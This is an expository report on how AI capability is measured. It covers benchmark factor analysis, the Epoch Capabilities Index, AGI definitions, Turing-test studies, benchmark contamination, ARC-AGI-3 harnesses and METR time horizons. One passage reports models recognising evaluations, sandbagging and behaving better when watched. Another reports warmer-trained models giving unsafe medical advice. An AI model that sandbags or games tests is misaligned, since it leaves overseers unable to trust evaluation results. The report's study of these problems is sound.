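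The general factor may mostly reflect model size. Kearns (2026) argues this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using results from a public leaderboard of open models. Ordinary factor analysis does not account for size, so the effect of size looks like an ability. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities produce the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, which predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish how large those models are, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test on them.

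### What remains after the general component

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares how the same models rank on different benchmarks. The median correlation between two rankings is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates also raises these correlations, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

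*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explained about half the variation in Epoch's benchmark data, with positive weights on all the leading benchmarks. Only one other component was even borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

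Epoch's analyst gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want all the abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

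### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), describes its method. They wanted to follow progress over many years, which no single benchmark allows. Early models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, later models all score near 100% on an easy one, and the period in between, when scores can distinguish models, may last only months.

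The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped logistic curve connects them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score rises with ability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI have a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

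In practice, Epoch knows the scores and has to work back to the abilities. Suppose a new model scores 70% on WeirdML and 80% on ARC-AGI:

- WeirdML alone implies an ability of 145.4 + ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ 0.08, or about 156.
- ARC-AGI alone implies 145.4 + ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.21, or about 152.

No single ability value predicts both scores exactly. The value with the smallest total squared error is about 153, which predicts 65% and 83%. The index therefore underrates this model at machine learning and overrates it at puzzles.

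In the real calculation, Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from every available score, and requires at least four informative scores per model. It uses no release dates or computing power data. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Because the curve depends only on differences, Epoch sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scored 161.7, with a 90% interval of about 159 to 165. Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 162.5, but its interval also begins at about 159, so it is unclear which model was more capable.

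A single score cannot show how a model's abilities vary between fields. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low on the general index despite being very good in its field. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The general index can also overrate a model whose developers trained it with particular benchmarks in mind, and it leaves out abilities that the benchmarks do not test. Ho and colleagues add that benchmarks rarely reproduce the complications of real work.

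The order of models on the scale is more secure than the distances between them. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals come from modelling assumptions, such as the logistic curve, as they do with IQ. Someone could stretch the top of the scale, bend every benchmark's curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The ranking of models would stay the same, but equal gaps would become unequal. Epoch found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and the size of that acceleration depends on how the scale is spaced.

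### Ten domains of human ability

The ECI uses whatever benchmarks people have run. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its list of the abilities a machine would need on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of the human mind. That theory summarizes about a century of factor analyses of human tests. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those. The paper selects ten broad domains and gives each 10% of the total score. A system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten scores 100%, which is the paper's threshold for AGI.

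| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning in new situations | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
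| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing new memories. One task in that domain is to take a correction from a user and apply it unprompted from then on. A person does this without trying, but a language model's parameters normally stay the same after training. What a user told it last week is available only if the harness saved a record and supplies it again. A system whose harness keeps good records might pass some of these tests, and the testers would then have to decide whether those records count as the system's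 memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the profile "jagged", meaning that it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easier. GPT-5 could do calculus but could not remember a story from one day to the next. The scoring hides part of this unevenness because it stops at the level of an educated adult. A model that knows more history than any living person still gets no more than 10% for general knowledge.

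The framework leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not directly predict automation. Anyone can try its tasks by hand, but the test isn't automated, which may be why scores are slow to appear. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% figure describes a model from August 2025 and is no guide to models released since.

### How an average hides a gap

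Adding up ten domains lets a strength make up for a weakness. Take two invented systems with four equally important abilities, each scored out of 100:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95 | 60 |
| Reasoning | 95 | 60 |
| Language | 95 | 60 |
| Memory for new events | 5 | 60 |
| Arithmetic mean | 72.5 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 45.5 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 17.3 | 60 |
| Minimum | 5 | 60 |

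The ordinary average ranks A well ahead, though A forgets nearly everything that happens to it. The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum all rank B first, because they give more weight to low scores. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so one very low score pulls the whole result down. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores more, and the minimum counts only the lowest score.

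Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), treats these averages as one family, each calculated by raising every score to a power p, averaging the results, and taking the p-th root. The arithmetic mean has p = 1 and the harmonic mean p = −1. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the less a system's strengths make up for its weaknesses. Fourati plots the score over a range of p and summarizes it by the area under the curve. A system with even abilities has a flat, high curve, while A's would drop steeply.

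This reduces the influence of any one choice of p, though someone still has to choose the range. Strict averages can also fail to show progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so their geometric means across the ten domains are both zero, despite thirty points of progress between them. Fourati makes a similar complaint about the minimum, which changes only when the weakest ability improves.

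The right average depends on how a job uses the abilities. A hospital ward assistant has to remember this morning's instructions, reason about them and explain them to a patient. The assistant will fail if any one of these abilities is missing, so an average close to the lowest score is the best guide. A help desk that sends each question to the most suitable system can usually ignore A's memory.

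Choosing the tests also determines how much each ability counts toward the score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. It now lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two question-and-answer tests that were standard a few years ago, as legacy evaluations. Replacing older tests keeps the index useful for comparing new models, but it also somewhat changes which abilities "intelligence" refers to in the index's name.

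### The case against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think no choice of weights can solve this problem. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they reject what they call the linear model, in which AI advances from narrow competence to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that are superhuman at some things and far worse than people at others.

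They argue that any calculation of overall intelligence has to divide up all possible tasks, weight them and combine the results. One formula may give 3.56, but an equally plausible one will give a very different answer. Using people as the standard only hides these choices because, as Chollet also argued, people are specialists too. Recognising objects in a cluttered room, for example, takes very complex processing, yet there is no obvious reason to put it on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thought.

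Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did informally, but they think it varies along a great many dimensions. They call human intelligence "familiar" because we know which abilities usually go together, and they think AI is likely to be "strange", with superhuman insight and surprising blunders even within one subject. If so, a blunder that no child would make and a high score on an IQ test are equally weak evidence of how broadly able a system is. The IQ score is weak evidence because psychologists have observed the link between IQ puzzles and wider competence only in humans.

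The argument is strongest when each of two systems is better than the other at something. Most people find ARC-style puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce both orderings, and whether the person or the model scores higher overall depends on how the tasks are weighted. The argument is weaker when one system is at least as good as the other at everything. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights still determine the size of the gap, which is zero if only memory storage counts and 70 points out of 100 if only reasoning does.

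### Generality without an inner quantity

Some of these difficulties come from the assumption that a test should detect a hidden property called intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping that assumption. They separate three assumptions that are often held together. Generality is the aim of doing well across many tasks. Stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks captures what matters. Realism is the belief that a real inner capacity explains success. In their view, only generality is necessary, and the basic measure is a system's expected performance on a task drawn from a stated distribution.

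Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for good average performance across all three sports. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" from which skill at every sport should follow, and never finds one that fits them all. The first engineer can aim for breadth, and measure it, without believing in athletic intelligence. But the example is not evidence against athletic intelligence, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports make incompatible demands.

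Dhar and colleagues, like Rabanser and colleagues, object that an average doesn't show which tasks a system will fail. For example, if tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder succeeds 50% of the time, and so does a system that solves half the tasks at every level. To tell such systems apart, Dhar and colleagues plot the success rate against difficulty, calculate how widely the successes are spread across difficulties, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. By their formula, the first system is about twice as general as the second.

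This works only when comparing systems of similar ability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 has a much smaller spread than one that solves everything up to difficulty 4, so it counts as eight times as general, although it can do far less. The measure also needs a scale of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues relate difficulty to the resources a task requires, but a jagged profile means that people and machines need different amounts of effort for the same tasks. Their proposal removes the hidden quantity, but someone still has to choose and rank the tasks.

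### Can a flawed index still predict?

Epoch's researchers accept much of this criticism. Ho and colleagues write that a single number obviously cannot capture everything a model can do, but defend it because it gives useful results. It can reasonably be compared to a consumer price index. Statisticians choose the basket of goods, other baskets would give other figures, and nobody thinks that one hidden price determines all the rest. Governments still use the index to set pensions and plan budgets. Psychometric g is useful in a similar way, since it predicts people's job performance and education even though psychologists disagree about what causes g.

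Ho and colleagues tested how well their index predicts time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. Both the index and time horizons rise with release date, and this shared trend probably explains part of the fit.

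Predicting scores on particular benchmarks is a harder test of the index. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variation on average. Its errors follow patterns within model families. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A buyer who wants a coding agent would therefore benefit from looking at coding results as well as the index.

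The reason for the correlations matters for tasks that no benchmark covers. If one deep ability produces them, a high index is good evidence that a model will cope with an unfamiliar task. If they arise because developers improve many abilities separately, the index will predict well only for the abilities developers have worked on. Epoch's analyst suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results still follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so it is hard for them to tell which tasks are unusual for it.

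## What do fluent language and benchmark scores show?

Capability indices combine benchmark scores, so faults in the benchmarks carry over into the indices. A score records only how many tasks a model completed. To conclude that the model can reason, program or learn, we have to assume that it could not have completed the tasks without that ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

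GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, became a standard test of reasoning in language models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use it to distinguish three things that a benchmark connects: the phenomenon (reasoning in several steps), the task (answering the problems) and the metric (whether the final number matches the key). A model can reason correctly but get the answer wrong because of a multiplication error, or get it right because the problem was in its training data. Models did much worse when other researchers gave them new problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of the original problems had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support.

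Most benchmarks offer less support than GSM8K. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and just 53% came with any evidence of validity. A benchmark without such evidence may still be good, but its users have to take that on trust. The review covers papers up to 2024 and may miss tests that companies released without peer review.

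### Fluency and the Turing test

Someone who can talk easily about kidney disease has usually studied it, so fluency is decent evidence of knowledge in people. It is weaker evidence in a language model, because pretraining directly rewards plausible text. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is the person.

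Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, report the first controlled experiment in which a machine passed this three-party version. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one they thought was human. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They told some models to act like a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, leaves out full stops, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much.

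| System | Games in which the interrogator picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person nearly three times in four. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which each interrogator spoke to one partner and judged whether it was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. The GPT-4.5 test was harder for the machine because interrogators could compare it with a person directly.

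Passing the test shows that a model can stand in for a stranger in a short text chat. That matters for fraud and for jobs made up of brief conversations. Participants who used chatbots every day were no better than others at spotting the machine. But the results don't closely follow ability. GPT-4o could write working programs, yet it did no better than ELIZA, which some interrogators took for a person because they thought an AI would never be so rude. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without adding to the model's knowledge, partly by instructing it to appear less knowledgeable.

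The interrogators' methods explain this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to convince the interrogator. This is a fair defence of the result, but it shows only that the machine is better at seeming human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is at most indirect evidence of intelligence. Longer conversations, or expert interrogators with money at stake, might produce different results.

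### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

Benchmarks check answers against a key instead of relying on a fallible interrogator, but the key can be wrong and the model may have seen it. Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark made from bugs in real software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers had screened its 500 problems, and stopped reporting scores on it eighteen months later.

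OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination, meaning test material that was in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over as many as fifteen turns, varying the approach to draw out any memorized material. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced the new line of code and its correct location. The projects used in the test are public, and AI developers train models on public code, so contamination can happen without any intention to cheat.

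OpenAI also asked engineers to check 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently. At least 59% had serious faults. One hidden test would accept only a repair containing a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. Another problem's description covered one fault, but its tests checked repairs to three. The faulty problems come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model working only from the descriptions should rarely score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. When scores are this high, a gain of a few points may come from better memory of the answers and be weak evidence of better programming.

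OpenAI is not a neutral judge of this benchmark, because it sells models that the benchmark ranks. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the test "Flawed", and Epoch's earlier estimate of a 5 to 10% error rate now looks too low.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, a harder test on which the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests lower scores by rejecting correct repairs, while others raise them by checking so little that incomplete repairs pass. If every broken task had rejected correct repairs, no model could have scored much more than 70%, so the leading models must have passed a fair number of broken tasks.

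### Narrow tasks, and models that recognise a test

Even a clean test with a perfect answer key covers only the tasks its makers chose. All the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects written in Python. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark. Competitors may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a model can handle awkward numbers.

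A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In one of the contaminated programming problems, GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior" and designed its repair accordingly, which can raise a score. In other experiments, models have deliberately scored lower than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests of propensity, a model that knows someone is watching may behave better than it otherwise would. Testers can't detect any of this from a score alone, so they also have to read the model's reasoning and compare its behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use.

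### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 to avoid many of these problems. Its designers invented 135 small games, kept 110 of them private, and tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

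The score rewards learning from few moves. For each completed level, testers divide the number of actions a typical successful human player needed by the number the AI needed, and square the result:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. Credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels count for more. A total of 62.7% could mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on some levels and failed the rest.

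When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it completely. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. A run ends once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns about 4% or more, and scores below 1% mean the models completed hardly any levels.

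The harness caused some of these low scores, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Without retraining the model, OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, which replaces an overlong record with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

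GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra with each harness at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before acting.

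| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when the effort is the same. With the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on how much reasoning the model does at each turn, presumably because it has so much to reconstruct. With the adapter, effort hardly affects the score. In the bottom row, the model was set to do no private reasoning and should have had little of it to preserve, yet its score still rose by more than 60 points. This suggests that preserved reasoning is only part of the explanation, and that the handling of long records probably matters a good deal too.

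The Standard harness compares companies' models under identical conditions, and it also tests whether a model can write notes good enough to replace its own memory. The Provider Adapter measures how well the model learns when it can remember what it was thinking, as the human testers could. This makes it the better guide to Astra's ability and the fairer comparison with people. The adapter supplies memory but no strategy, and Astra did well with it across the private games. The news site The Next Web was more critical, with the headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That would be a good objection if the adapter contained knowledge of the games, as some harnesses do. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes one, built by researchers around a few public games, that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another.

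Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would still need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, but it says that frontier models have not followed this pattern. The failed prediction counts in Astra's favour because ARC Prize designed the test to find what AI lacked.

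ARC Prize still does not say that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover a small part of that range of skills. The games have a fixed format, respond to the same action in the same way every time, and have a definite way to win. A job, a negotiation or a research project often has none of these features. ARC Prize had said at the launch, before the machines won, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

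The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on many puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence includes a Gemini model that used those tests' colour numbering without having been given it. Developers could likewise have generated thousands of practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful, but outsiders cannot rule out that it happened.

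Success on one kind of puzzle can also be a poor predictor of success on another. In ARC Prize's results for autumn 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score 78.1% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 presents every example at the start, while ARC-AGI-3 makes the system find its own evidence. Differences in harness may account for some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, but anyone who had treated ARC-AGI-2 as a general measure of learning would have expected a much smaller gap.

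### When a high score was right

Much of the ability that benchmark scores show is real. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, and GPT-6 Astra 97.6% in September 2026.

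Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. The first and last scores therefore come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can explain only a little of the rise. If we leave out all 19 faulty problems and assume that the early model's few successes were on sound ones, its score goes up from 5% to about 8%.

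Contamination was also a reasonable worry. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, while Epoch holds back the rest. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The groups are too small for the difference to mean much, but leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern.

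The best evidence that the rise in FrontierMath scores reflected real growth in mathematical ability comes from outside the benchmark. AI systems have now proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they could not have memorised solutions that nobody had found. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. People who attributed the rise in scores to memorisation were wrong. FrontierMath had a high rate of errors, perhaps higher than SWE-bench Verified's, but a rise from 5% to 97.6% is far too large for those errors to obscure. By the end of SWE-bench Verified's use, developers were comparing scores only a few points apart, and errors could obscure differences that small.

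Models still fall short of a perfect score on harder mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty, from those that people and earlier AI systems had left unsolved, so 3% is more impressive than it looks. The result also shows that near-perfect scores on problems with known answers do not carry over to every open problem on a modest budget.

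### The evaluation gap

Mathematics is unusual because a proof that is correct in a test is just as correct outside it. In most other fields, pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem researchers and policymakers call the evaluation gap. Systems usually do worse in use than their scores suggest because real tasks are less tidy than test questions, and measuring the shortfall in workplaces requires studies of actual work. Tests can also understate a system's ability, as they did when a harness that did not retain information made GPT-5.6 Sol look far less able than it was.

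Part of the gap comes from behaviour that tests of ability do not cover. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more sympathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. A buyer comparing those scores would have seen no reason to avoid the warmer models, and many users would probably have preferred talking to them. Companies and governments rely partly on pre-release tests to decide whether a model is safe to offer to the public. A score that is too high may waste a customer's money, but if a test underestimates a dangerous ability, a model can be released without anyone noticing that it has that ability.

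## How well do AI systems do real work?

The best-known attempt to compare AI with actual work comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR times people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI agent fails half the time. That length is the agent's time horizon. It measures how hard the task is for people, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

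### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

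METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

- p is the probability that the agent succeeds.
- t is the length of the task.
- a is higher for more able agents.
- b is the amount by which each doubling of length lowers the agent's chances.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) notes in *tdko's Shortform*. The left side of the equation is zero at 50% and ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes 2.45 doublings, so b is 1.39 ÷ 2.45, or about 0.57. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its predicted success rate reaches 95% only for tasks of less than four minutes and 99% for tasks of about half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many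 more very short tasks.

The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new set because the old one had too few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 80% success, its horizon was only about an hour, so a manager could give it a day's work only if failure half the time was acceptable.

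### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose an agent runs a company's payroll in twenty steps, from collecting timesheets to sending payments, and a mistake at any step makes the result wrong. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the whole payroll comes out right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 82%. To get nine payrolls in ten right, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

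Checking an agent's work can help more than making the agent slightly more accurate. Suppose a checker catches four in five mistakes, and the agent retries each of those steps once with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time instead of 95%, and the whole payroll 79% of the time instead of 36%. Software tests provide this kind of check with little effort, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change, but a payment sent to the wrong bank account is harder to recover.

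Real failures are less evenly spread than this arithmetic assumes. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes. If it failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes (137 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5), but the measured figure is 25 minutes. Success falls off unevenly because GPT-5 can't do some short tasks and can easily do some long ones. METR found that among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

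### Length is only one kind of difficulty

A common criticism of time horizons is that they mix a task's length with the specialist knowledge it requires. An engineer may need a day to find a flaw in an encryption program, mostly because she first has to read about encryption. A language model already knows much of that material, so its success may be evidence of wide knowledge more than of an ability to sustain a long project. METR does exclude one kind of false length by counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But it does not separately measure how much a person must know before starting.

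It is also difficult to measure how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for failed attempts and small samples. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong too, and the public data can't show whether it did.

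Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems from METR's older data. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked usable human times and relied on an expert's figure. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve for how difficulty rises with task length, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

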